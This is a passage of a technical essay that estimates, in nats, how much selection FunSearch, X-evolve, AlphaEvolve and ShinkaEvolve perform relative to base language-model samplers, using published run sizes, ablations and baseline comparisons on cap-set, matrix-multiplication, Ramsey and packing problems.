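FunSearch took about two million programs to find the full-sized set, a sample count of 14.5 nats. The horizontal axis of the results graph ends at 2.5 million programs per run. If all five base sampler runs went that far, they made 12.5 million independent draws without a success. By the rule of three, the base sampler's success probability is then below 2.4 × 10^(−7) with 95% confidence, so the rarity of success is at least 15.2 nats. If each run stopped at one million programs instead, the lower bound is 14.3 nats.

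The KL divergence has a much lower floor. FunSearch succeeded in 40% of its runs, and the data-processing bound for that rate is

0.4 × ln( 0.4 / (2.4 × 10^(−7)) ) + 0.6 × ln 0.6 = 5.7 − 0.3 = 5.4 nats.

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Sample count of one successful run | 14.5 |
| Rarity of success under the base sampler | at least 15.2 |
| KL divergence from the base sampler, all runs | at least 5.4 |
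| KL divergence from the base sampler, successful runs only | at least 15.2 |

The bound for all runs is lower because the divergence averages over everything FunSearch returns, and three of its five runs returned smaller sets. The bound of 5.4 nats doesn't count any selection in those three runs, even though the base sampler might almost never write programs as good as theirs. For successful runs alone, the success rate is 100% by definition and the bound rises to the full 15.2 nats.

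We would make better use of the same experiment by counting a run as successful if it beats the best program from all 12.5 million base draws. The chance that one further base draw beats that program is again below 2.4 × 10^(−7) with 95% confidence. If all five FunSearch runs passed this easier test, the estimated success rate would be 100% and the estimated bound on the divergence would be 15.2 nats. Checking this would require the final score of every run.

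Five runs are also too few to estimate FunSearch's own success rate precisely. Two of the five succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 85%. Over that range, the bound for all runs goes from 0.6 to 12.6 nats.

The success counts alone do not show that FunSearch beats its base sampler. If two successes fell at random among ten runs, both would land in the FunSearch group 22% of the time. With a success probability of 2.4 × 10^(−7) per draw, the base sampler would also find the set in about 45% of runs of 2.5 million draws. The average score is better evidence. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that the skeleton and feeding programs back into the prompt were both particularly critical for finding good solutions.

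The rarity bound is close to the sample count because the developers gave the control runs about the same budget as FunSearch. The true rarity could be 20 nats or 200, so the similarity between 14.5 and 15.2 nats does not mean that FunSearch did about as well as plain sampling would have.

There is also no matching ceiling on the distance from the base sampler. Two million draws and a 40% success rate give a ceiling of 14.5 + 0.9 = 15.4 nats for the successful runs, but only relative to the averaged proposal distribution. The floor of 15.2 nats is relative to the base sampler, so the two numbers do not bound the same quantity.

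The KL divergence from the base sampler might be infinite if we measure it over exact texts. FunSearch used *nucleus sampling* at 0.95, which draws each token only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Any text with a token outside that group has zero probability. If FunSearch returns a program that has zero probability under the starting prompt, the log ratio for that program is infinite. The bounds above avoid this problem because they depend only on whether a run succeeded.

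### Progress within the best run

*Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), a critical review of FunSearch, gives exact counts for the best run. Davis obtained them from one of the developers. The last column, added here, gives the logarithm of each count.

| Model calls | Vectors missing from I(15,10) | Sample count (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 | – |
| 840 | 468 | 6.7 |
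| 88,548 | 75 | 11.4 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 | 14.4 |

The first 840 calls closed 60% of the gap. Finding the last 75 vectors took 95% of all the calls, but this added only 3.0 nats to the logarithm of the sample count. Stopping after 5% of the calls would have left a set 97.5% of the full size.

The starting function gave a set of 1,842 vectors before the model had written anything, so that part of the result comes from the skeleton. The skeleton also includes a human insight. An earlier FunSearch run had found I(12,7), and the researchers noticed that its program treated the twelve positions in groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the entries within any group left it unchanged. They then rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry, which made the search space much smaller and made it feasible to find I(15,10).

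The two million programs do not include those from the I(12,7) runs or the ideas the researchers tried and dropped. The five base-sampler runs also used the improved skeleton, so the 15.2 nats measure rarity after the researchers made the problem easier.

### The cap set of 512 vectors

FunSearch also searched for cap sets directly. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 vectors, and FunSearch found one with 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that only 4 of 140 experiments reached this size, so we can correct for the failures.

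The paper reports that its results took on the order of 10^6 samples, but gives no separate figure for eight dimensions. This probably means about a million samples per experiment, since a single successful search for I(15,10) took two million. On that assumption, each experiment contributes ln 10^6, or 13.8 nats. One experiment in 35 succeeded, which adds ln 35, or 3.6 nats, so the published result is at most 17.4 nats from the averaged proposal distribution.

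Because there were only four successes, the correction for failed runs is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 4.9 nats. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that each experiment drew one million programs. If each drew two million, the ceiling would be 18.1 nats.

The paper reports no base-sampler control for this problem, so there is no comparable lower bound. Even a good control would not have raised the data-processing bound much. With a success rate of 4 in 140, the bound would be only 0.3 nats even if the base success probability were as low as the limit for I(15,10). It is this small because it depends only on whether runs succeed, and almost every run fails. A lower threshold, such as beating 496 or some smaller size, might give a much higher bound.

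### Random mutations and uniform choice

All these figures depend on what we compare the search with. One comparison in the supplement replaces the language model with hand-written random mutations but keeps the same skeleton and evolutionary procedure.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues built each mutation by inserting a new variable at a random place in the program. The variable held the result of a random operation, such as a multiplication, a logarithm or a sum, applied to existing variables or random constants. Each mutation also deleted or altered some of the existing operations. The researchers tuned the procedure so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but they kept finding operations they had to add by hand.

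Despite this help, the random mutations plateaued. After more than 50 million programs, a sample count of 17.7 nats, no run had come within 240 vectors of the full-sized set. FunSearch's best run was 75 vectors short after 88,548 calls. The language model got closer with less than a five-hundredth as many programs, a difference of 6.3 nats. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because its result is the best of five runs.

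We cannot apply the rule of three to these 50 million failures, because each program descended from earlier ones. The failures are weak evidence of how often an unselected chain of random mutations would succeed. But they show that a higher sample count can accompany a worse result, and that 17.7 nats of selection among random edits achieved less than 11.4 nats of selection among a language model's suggestions.

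Uniform choice among all sets of 512 vectors is a much more extreme comparison. There are 3^8 = 6,561 vectors in eight dimensions, and *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calculates that there are about 10^779 ways to choose 512 of them. One particular set therefore has a surprisal of about 1,793 nats, about a hundred times the 17.4 nats above.

That number describes one specific set, but many others would have done as well. Shifting every vector by the same amount or applying an invertible linear map modulo 3 turns a cap set into another cap set. These operations can produce up to about 10^34 different cap sets of the same size, which would reduce the rarity by 79 nats. There may also be cap sets of 512 vectors that these operations can't produce from this one, and nobody has counted them.

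Uniform choice is also a poor model of any search a mathematician would run. Eight-dimensional space contains about 7.2 million triples that sum to zero, and a random set of 512 vectors includes about 3,400 of them on average. The skeleton avoids all of them automatically. The starting function gives every vector the same priority, so the skeleton takes them in dictionary order and selects exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s, a cap set of 256. The skeleton therefore produces a valid set half as large as the record before the search begins, and the 1,793 nats can't be used to estimate how much selection FunSearch applied.

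### The contributions of the model and the skeleton

The skeleton also shortens what the model has to write. A list of 512 vectors has 4,096 digits, but a priority function that generates the set can fit on a page. The admissible set behind the paper's best bound on the growth factor has more than 200,000 vectors, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues contrast with the few lines of code that generate it. A language model is much more likely to write a short function with a regular pattern than a long list of correct digits.

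Without a skeleton, FunSearch's results were much worse on average, and none of the five runs succeeded. The model had to write code that put all possible vectors in order, and the same greedy rule then built a set from that order. This is close to the original task, since a priority function also determines an order. With the skeleton, however, the model only has to write a rule for judging one vector at a time, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole program.

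Conventional search does not scale as well as FunSearch. The researchers searched for the smaller set I(12,7) with a standard solver that treats the choice of vectors as a large system of logical constraints. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each, with and without extra constraints from earlier mathematical work, and neither version found the set. FunSearch found it in 3 of 5 runs.

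All three of those sets had the rotational symmetry, although fewer than 1% of full-sized I(12,7) sets do. The evaluator scores only size, so it cannot have selected for symmetry among full-sized sets. Three uniform draws from the full-sized sets would all be symmetric with a probability of less than one in a million, a surprisal of more than 13.8 nats. These nats come from the way the search writes programs. A loop that handles each group of positions alike is short, ordinary code, and FunSearch's bias toward shorter programs may also have helped.

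Davis argues that the model contributed no mathematics, because nobody tells it what problem it is working on. It sees two functions and writes a third, and the evolutionary algorithm handles everything else. He adds that even a model with superhuman mathematical ability could not use that ability in this setup. Davis slightly overstates how little the model sees, since the published function header for cap sets includes a comment about adding a vector "to the cap set". But Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with him. They describe the model as a source of diverse, syntactically correct programs with occasional interesting ideas, and doubt that it uses much context about the problem.

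The base sampler's low success rate, and therefore the 15.2 nats, reflects the developers' choice of prompt as well as Codey's limits. The starting prompt contains little more than a function that returns zero. The same model might succeed more often if the prompt explained the problem and suggested an approach.

### Later reimplementations

In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rebuilt FunSearch so that mathematicians could use it cheaply with newer models. Ellenberg, who specializes in cap sets, also worked on the original. They ran seven models eight times each on the eight-dimensional cap set problem. The largest set from these 56 runs had 448 vectors, well short of the original's 512.

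Each run had a budget of two million tokens, with prompt tokens weighted by their lower price. If each program used about 500 weighted tokens, a run sampled about 4,000 programs, or ln 4,000 ≈ 8.3 nats. That is a small fraction of FunSearch's budget, and even at full scale FunSearch failed in 136 of 140 experiments.

Ellenberg and colleagues also ran one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with fifty times the budget. This added 3.9 nats to the sample count but did not help: the two long runs reached 370 and 349 vectors, while the best of the eight short runs reached 379. The researchers suggest that a model may depend too heavily on its own earlier programs, which fill its prompts, and they recommend many short searches over one long one. Draws late in a run may increase the sample count while adding almost nothing to the selection.

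They also warn that any model trained after FunSearch's publication may have seen the record-breaking program. Such a model could succeed far more often than Codey did, because it might recall the answer.

### X-evolve and the cost of a sample

Zhai and colleagues' system, X-evolve, gets many candidates from each call to the model. The model writes a priority function, marks some snippets as adjustable, and lists several options for each. A separate algorithm then tries combinations of the options, at first randomly and then gradually favouring options that have appeared in high-scoring programs. When several rounds in a row bring no improvement, X-evolve puts the best combination into later prompts. One function had 31 marked snippets with three options each, which makes about 6 × 10^14 programs from a single response. Using this function, X-evolve found an admissible set that raised the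 lower bound on the growth factor from 2.2202, FunSearch's best, to 2.2203.

Zhai and colleagues report that X-evolve needs up to a hundred times fewer model calls than FunSearch, typically about 10^4 instead of 10^6. On the eight-dimensional cap set problem, X-evolve found a set of 512 vectors in 3 of 5 runs, each with a budget of 20,000 calls. The call budget contributes 9.9 nats and the failed runs add 0.5, compared with 17.4 nats for FunSearch.

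But the bound depends on the number of candidates the search chooses from, which in X-evolve is the number of programs it evaluates. In a test on a related graph problem, the version that tried 64 programs at a time reached its best average result after about 1.4 million evaluations, or 14.1 nats. The cap set runs may have used more evaluations. If each call led to at least four rounds of 64 programs, 20,000 calls would mean over five million evaluations, or 15.4 nats. By this measure, X-evolve did about as much selection as a FunSearch run. It saved money because running a short program costs much less than calling a large model, and Zhai and colleagues note that evaluation may become the new bottleneck.

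X-evolve succeeded in 60% of its cap set runs, compared with FunSearch's 3%. Part of the improvement came from restarts. X-evolve runs four searches in parallel and regularly replaces the worse two with new ones. Without this step, none of five runs found a cap set of size 512.

Another likely cause is the prompt. Zhai and colleagues told the model that the score depends on relationships between certain positions in the vector, including each position and its mirror image counted from the end. FunSearch's record-setting program uses the same comparison. The prompt may therefore have given X-evolve part of what FunSearch took 140 experiments to find, and X-evolve's sample count excludes those experiments. X-evolve's main models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 4, also came out after the FunSearch paper, so their training data may have included the winning program.

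## AlphaEvolve: thousands of samples and fifteen mutations

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, needs far fewer model samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system, state that thousands of samples suffice where FunSearch used millions. A thousandfold drop removes ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the sample count. That is nearly half of the 14.5 nats behind FunSearch's admissible set. (All figures in nats in this section are original calculations.)

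### What AlphaEvolve changes

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop but can change an entire file of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch's model wrote a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The model edits a long file by specifying passages to find and their replacements, but it can rewrite everything in a short one.

AlphaEvolve uses two of Google's general-purpose models. Gemini 2.0 Flash generates many candidates quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ones.

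The prompts also contain much more information, including several earlier programs with their scores. Users can add equations, advice or whole research papers. The model can write instructions for later prompts, and the system evolves these instructions alongside the programs.

Finally, AlphaEvolve can take much longer to evaluate each candidate. FunSearch needed a score within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single program. It saves time by testing new programs on easy cases first.

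### Where the missing samples went

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls the drop from millions to thousands of samples "remarkable and unexpected" and asks for a deep understanding of how it came about. He sees most of the other changes as the kind of progress one expects between two generations of a program.

The white paper compares the typical behaviour of the two systems, not two runs on the same problem, so we can't divide the 6.9 nats exactly among causes. AlphaEvolve may need fewer samples partly because it uses more computation to evaluate each one. Its limit of 100 compute-hours per evaluation is 300 times FunSearch's 20 minutes, and ln 300 is 5.7 nats. At these limits, evaluating a million FunSearch programs would take about 333,000 hours, and evaluating a thousand AlphaEvolve programs would take 100,000. Typical evaluations may be much shorter in both systems,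 but a thousandfold drop in samples doesn't necessarily mean a thousandfold drop in computation.

Better models account for some of the rest. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. On one of the simpler problems, 50 experiments used a cheap model and 20 used a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, a difference of only 0.7 nats. The ratio tended to be larger on harder problems, and on one of these the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

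But thousands of samples from a newer model are not enough for every problem. In Ellenberg and colleagues' reimplementation of FunSearch, runs with newer models sampled roughly 4,000 programs each and still fell well short of the record cap set.

Models can also have memorized answers. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to study *Ramsey numbers*. R(r,s) is the smallest n such that every network of n points contains either r points that are all linked to each other or s points with no links among them. If a network of n points contains neither, then R(r,s) is at least n + 1. For R(3,3) and R(3,4), AlphaEvolve reproduced suitable networks that the model had memorized. When the base sampler has memorized the answer, the rarity of success is close to zero.

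The same study improved nine lower bounds, and memory may have helped there too. For R(4,13), whose bound rose from 138 to 139, the winning program starts from the same kind of algebraic network that mathematicians used for the previous record, then improves it by a different method.

The effect of the prompt is easier to see, because Georgiev and colleagues changed it while keeping the problem fixed. The goal of one problem is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every d-th term stays between −2 and 2, for every d. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. When the researchers suggested sequences that are at least approximately multiplicative, it reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

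An even smaller hint helped in another problem, which asked for small sets of points in a finite plane of q² points. For every point in the plane, the set had to contain all the other points of some line through it. AlphaEvolve's first sets were only about q log q points smaller than the whole plane. The researchers then told it that a saving of about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets with savings proportional to q^(3/2), and eventually matched the known result.

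A hint in the starting prompt changes the base sampler. Success becomes more likely, so the search needs fewer samples, but neither the success probability nor the sample count includes the work that went into the hint. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did better when an expert on the problem used it than when a non-expert did.

The choice of problem matters for the same reason. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. Mathematicians suggested most of the problems AlphaEvolve succeeded on and advised on how to set them up. Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to find. Such problems may have a much higher success probability per sample than the ones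 FunSearch attempted.

We can correct for selection within the list of problems, but not for how people compiled it. We make this correction by treating the search as first picking a problem at random. If a fifth of the problems produce a record and readers see only those, the ceiling rises by ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Davis objected that the developers had described only the successes, and Georgiev and colleagues have since described the failures too.

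Davis also asked how many attempts with different settings the developers had made. That number could matter more. If they tried 20 configurations on a problem, each with the same budget, and published the best result, the ceiling would rise by another 3.0 nats.

### Fifteen mutations to a matrix multiplication program

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Nobody had improved on Strassen's method for complex numbers with a method of the same type. Davis doubts that the result has much practical value, because multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. For real matrices, the new method could therefore need more real multiplications than Strassen's.

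AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for the 48 multiplications; the model did not write them down itself. Matrix multiplication corresponds to a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a *tensor*. Any way of writing this tensor as a sum of 48 especially simple tensors gives a method with 48 multiplications. The program looks for such sums by starting from random numbers and adjusting them step by step to reduce the error. The evaluator rounds the results to whole or half numbers to ensure that the method is exact. It scores the program by the fewest multiplications it reaches and by the share of random starts that reach that number.

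The developers began with a standard program of this kind. The white paper shows the changes that led to faster matrix multiplication, and according to the caption, they required 15 mutations. The changes include random noise to encourage exploration, a penalty for numbers far from an integer or half-integer, and new ranges for the program's settings. The caption does not give the matrix size, so we have to assume the 15 mutations apply to the 4×4 case.

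Google DeepMind has not published the number of samples behind this result. For illustration, suppose that the search drew 3,000 samples in 15 generations of 200, and that the best program in each generation became the parent of the next. The sample count is then ln 3,000, or 8.0 nats. The lineage bound, which adds up the selection in each generation, is

15 × ( ln 200 − 199/200 ) = 64.5 nats.

The table shows how both numbers depend on the assumed total, with 15 generations in every row.

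| Assumed samples | Per generation | Sample count (nats) | Lineage bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 100 | 7.3 | 54.2 |
| 3,000 | 200 | 8.0 | 64.5 |
| 9,000 | 600 | 9.1 | 81.0 |
| 3,000,000 | 200,000 | 14.9 | 168.1 |

The thousandfold drop from the last row to the second lowers the sample-count figure by 6.9 nats and the lineage bound by 103.5 nats. The bound falls further because it loses 6.9 nats in each of the 15 generations.

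The 64.5 nats is an upper bound, and dividing the 3,000 samples equally among 15 generations gives the highest bound of any division. In a real run, many edits probably leave the score unchanged, and many samples go to branches that die out, so the true divergence from the neutral lineage could be 10 nats or less.

AlphaEvolve also keeps an archive instead of working in strict generations, so we need the weaker, archive version of the bound, which is 92.2 nats for 15 steps and 3,000 samples. Including the selection behind the other programs in each prompt could raise the bound above 2,000 nats.

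None of these bounds measures the distance from the base sampler, because 15 rewrites can change a program a great deal even without selection. Novikov and colleagues describe the changes as highly non-trivial, but noise and penalty terms are familiar techniques in machine learning. A Gemini model asked 15 times for improvements might add several of them without any score to guide it. To find out, we would need to run such chains and test how often the resulting programs reach 48 multiplications.

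### The "No evolution" ablation

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with an *ablation*, which removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Their "No evolution" ablation removes feedback from earlier programs, so the model receives the same initial program every time. This is close to best-of-n from the base sampler, provided that nothing else in the prompt changes during the run.

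They tested it on two tasks. One was tensor decomposition, the problem behind the matrix result, with results averaged over several matrix sizes. The other was the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve had raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

The results are curves of performance against the share of the compute budget used, each averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Novikov and colleagues conclude that every component they removed, including evolution, contributed a significant improvement. On tensor decomposition, the other ablations removed the larger model, the problem-specific context or the evolving instructions, or allowed changes only to the function that measures the program's error. All of these affected the results, which is consistent with the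 view that the model and the prompt both reduce the number of samples needed, but the ablations don't measure the size of that reduction.

We can't turn the curves into nats, because the horizontal axis runs from 0% to 100% of a budget of unstated size. Equal compute may not mean equal numbers of samples, since one version's programs may take longer to run. The vertical axis combines the results for all targets, so we can't tell how many runs reached any particular score.

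With those numbers, we could bound the KL divergence between the full system and the base sampler. Suppose that each of the three "No evolution" runs drew 3,000 samples and that none reached a certain score. By the rule of three, the rarity of that score would be at least 8.0 nats with 95% confidence. If all three runs of the full system reached it, that would show only that the system's success rate is above 37%, at the same confidence. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence would then be at least 2.3 nats. More seeds would raise this lower bound considerably.

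### Two levels of search

The matrix program illustrates a difficulty with counting samples. The model writes a program, which then runs its own search. For many of the mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues gave each evolved program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to look for a better construction.

Georgiev and colleagues call this *search mode*. They adopted it because calling a language model is slow, whereas checking a construction is often very fast. If each call produces only one construction, the search spends nearly all its time waiting for the model. In search mode, a single call produces a search program that can explore millions of constructions on its own.

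Suppose each of 3,000 programs tests a million constructions. The whole search then tests three billion, and ln(3 × 10^9) is 21.8 nats, compared with ln(3,000), or 8.0 nats, for the model samples. Both numbers can serve as upper bounds on the KL divergence of the final construction's distribution from a reference distribution, but the reference differs. For 21.8 nats, it is the average distribution of all the constructions the programs tried. The 8.0-nat bound uses the average result of writing one program and running it to the end. This treats the program's internal search as part of the sampler, so the extra 13.8 nats do not count as selection.

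The second choice makes more sense for measuring how far AlphaEvolve's output lies from what the model would produce unaided, because the model writes the internal search itself. The base sampler then consists of the model, its starting prompt, and the computer that runs the program. Giving every program ten times as long to run may improve the results without increasing the sample count.

If the evaluator runs each program from 100 random starts and keeps the best construction, the search chooses among 300,000 results instead of 3,000. This raises the ceiling for the construction by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to 12.6 nats. The ceiling for the program's text stays at 8.0 nats, because the random starts are just part of how the evaluator scores each program.

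In search mode, each new program also starts from the best construction so far and tries to improve it. Early programs tend to make large gains from simple or random starting points, and later ones specialize in fine adjustments. A series of programs therefore produces the final construction, and the last of them might do badly from a random start.

This makes the rarity of success depend on the starting point we give the base sampler. If we give it the record construction, a program that returns that construction unchanged equals the record, so success is common. If we give it a random starting point, even an exact copy of the last program may fail. A fair measurement would start each base draw from the same simple construction as the original search and allow it the same total running time.

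A count of tested constructions can also overstate how much useful search took place. On the first problem they tried, before they invented search mode, Georgiev and colleagues asked the model for a mathematical function directly. Because model calls were the bottleneck, their evaluator also scored thousands of simple variations of each function. This added at least 6.9 nats to the count of candidates, but the researchers had fixed the kinds of variation in advance, and the method did not do well. They got much better results by letting the model design the search than by asking it for constructions directly.

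The Ramsey results show how much a search program's design can matter. The program for R(3,13) first looks for a *circulant* network, in which the points lie on a circle and whether two points are linked depends only on the distance between them. A network of 50 points has 1,225 pairs, so a particular network has a surprisal of 849 nats under a uniform random choice. A circulant network of 50 points is set by only 25 yes-or-no choices, or 17.3 nats. A few lines of code therefore reduce the space for this part of the search by about 832 nats. Circulant networks are a standard tool in the field, so the model may not have needed much selection to suggest them.

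### Published run sizes

Georgiev and colleagues give the length of some runs. In one problem, the goal is to arrange thin triangles so that they overlap as much as possible and cover little area. AlphaEvolve beat a known construction within 5 to 10 evolution steps, or about one to two hours. In another experiment, they gave it hints from a paper on the finite-plane problem and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction, which took a few hundred iterations. A step can involve several samples in parallel, so we can't convert either figure to a sample count.

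They also found that the number of samples depends on how people run the system. With 20 parallel threads, AlphaEvolve broke a record much sooner than with 2, but it made more model calls in total. The threads share their best constructions, but each keeps sampling while the others work. Two runs with the same model, prompt and problem can therefore reach the same result after different numbers of samples.

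Later AlphaEvolve papers have not supplied the missing sample counts. Nagda and colleagues improved or matched 28 Ramsey bounds and published their constructions and search programs. They give no sample count in the main text, and in their outline of the procedure they state only that it repeats while compute budget remains.

Open-source systems of the same type are better documented. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) covers 121 runs of four such systems. A typical run of 100 iterations made about 134 model calls and produced about 100 programs (ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats). All 121 runs together proposed 10,672 different programs, or 9.3 nats. An AlphaEvolve run with thousands of samples would therefore be at least ten times as large as one of these typical runs.

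In the same records, a typical run used 1.7 million prompt tokens, or about 12,700 per call, and the model wrote about 4,000 tokens in reply. FunSearch's prompts held two short functions. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues that tokens make a fairer budget than proposals or model calls, which vary in how much compute they use. Measured in tokens, a thousandfold drop in samples is a smaller reduction in compute than it appears, because each AlphaEvolve sample probably involves far more text than a FunSearch sample did.

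## Independent sampling against evolution at equal budgets

The developers of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both reported that their systems did much worse without feedback from earlier programs. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a much smaller difference. They gave an evolutionary system and two simpler methods the same budget on nine mathematical problems, and the simpler methods did about as well. (All conversions to nats below are original calculations.)

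The evolutionary system was ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) of Sakana AI introduced. It works like AlphaEvolve but is designed to waste fewer samples. It more often selects parent programs that score well and have few children. Before running a new program, it compares the code with earlier programs, and if two are nearly identical, it uses a language model to judge whether the difference is meaningful. It also tracks which of several language models produces the largest improvements and calls that one more often.

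ShinkaEvolve's best-known result is in *circle packing*, where the goal is to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. It reached 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586, in 150 generations, which gives a ceiling of ln 150, or 5.0 nats. The count of 150 excludes programs that the similarity check rejected, although rejecting them is also selection. If the check rejected as many programs as it passed, the ceiling would be ln 300, or 5.7 nats.

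### Nine problems at 20 dollars each

One of the two simple methods is independent sampling, or best-of-n from the base sampler. The other, *sequential conditioned sampling*, works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, each prompt contains three random programs from the previous generation, along with their scores. These programs must run without errors but need not score well. After ten generations, the method restarts from scratch.

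Both simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve divided its calls among Pro and two cheaper models, Flash and Flash Lite. The prompts for all three methods contained as little mathematical advice as possible. The table shows each method's best result with a budget of 20 dollars per problem, with AlphaEvolve's published result for reference.

| Problem | Better if | Independent | Sequential | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
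|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
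| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. If independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve were equally likely to win each of the seven problems that weren't tied, independent sampling would win two or fewer 23% of the time. These results are therefore too few to rank the methods.

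With a $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations of one program each, or 6.2 to 6.7 nats. Gideoni and colleagues do not state how many programs the simple methods produced on the same budget, but they note that ShinkaEvolve was slightly cheaper per program. Independent sampling therefore probably stayed below 6.7 nats. To estimate uncertainties, the team ran the simple methods past the $20 limit, to 2,000 independent programs (7.6 nats) and 1,200 sequential ones (7.1 nats).

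Sequential sampling feeds earlier programs back into the prompt but never favours high scorers as parents. If every program ran without errors, the only selection would be the final choice among 1,200 programs, which could move the result at most 7.1 nats from the average output of the same process without selection. ShinkaEvolve selects parents throughout the search. For a ten-step lineage among 600 programs, the archive version of the lineage bound is 48.8 nats, even if we trace only one parent per prompt. ShinkaEvolve showed no clear advantage despite this higher bound. But the sequential prompts included scores, so the model could still borrow more from the better programs.

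### The uncertainty inequality and the kissing number

The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform. Neither is positive at the origin, but each stays non-negative beyond some distance from it. The product of the two distances can't fall below some constant C, and any example function gives an upper bound on C. In AlphaEvolve's formulation, a program builds the function from four polynomials and only has to find three numbers. All methods reached an upper bound of 0.3521, compared with 0.3523 before AlphaEvolve.

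This tie is weak evidence about how the search methods compare, because they may all have reached the best value that four polynomials allow. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by allowing eight polynomials and rescaling them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

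Sample counts can't measure this gain. If 0.3521 is the best possible value with four polynomials, then 0.3482 has probability zero under the old formulation, and its rarity is infinite. Under the new formulation, independent sampling found it on a small budget, so its rarity is probably below about 7 nats. People changed the formulation, just as people rewrote FunSearch's skeleton to build only symmetric sets.

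Restricting the search space had the opposite effect. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods found packings with radii summing to 2.514. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where a program has to construct a step function, all three stopped at 0.3824 when only ten steps were allowed. The methods again reached nearly the same limit, which was set by the formulation.

The kissing number problem differs because better solutions are known. Both simple methods stopped at 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve at 402, far below the 592 known before AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues observe that models often write out the arrangement directly and, at least in their first answer, do not extend known constructions. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown, but the researchers think it was much larger and that AlphaEvolve also had more mathematical guidance.

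Sampling continued to 2,000 independent programs, and none improved on 438. By the rule of three, the rarity of 593 under this base sampler is therefore at least 6.5 nats, with 95% confidence.

### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert advice to place circles at the corners and edges, use larger circles near the centre, and optimize the radii with a standard numerical package. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one, keeping the starting program and all other settings fixed. All three runs with the advice reached 2.63598, compared with only one of the three without it.

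If a run without advice succeeds a third of the time, one success takes three such runs on average. The advice would then replace about ln 3, or 1.1 nats, of sampling. But six runs are too few to measure this well. If four successes fell at random among the six runs, three would land in the group with advice 20% of the time.

The same advice made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling's from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct errors they had seen ShinkaEvolve make, and that other methods make different errors. In an earlier version of their work, they gave independent sampling an exact function for computing the largest possible radii, and independent sampling then found the record packing within 1,000 samples. The value of a hint in nats therefore depends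 on the method it is given to.

### Experiments in which evolution helped

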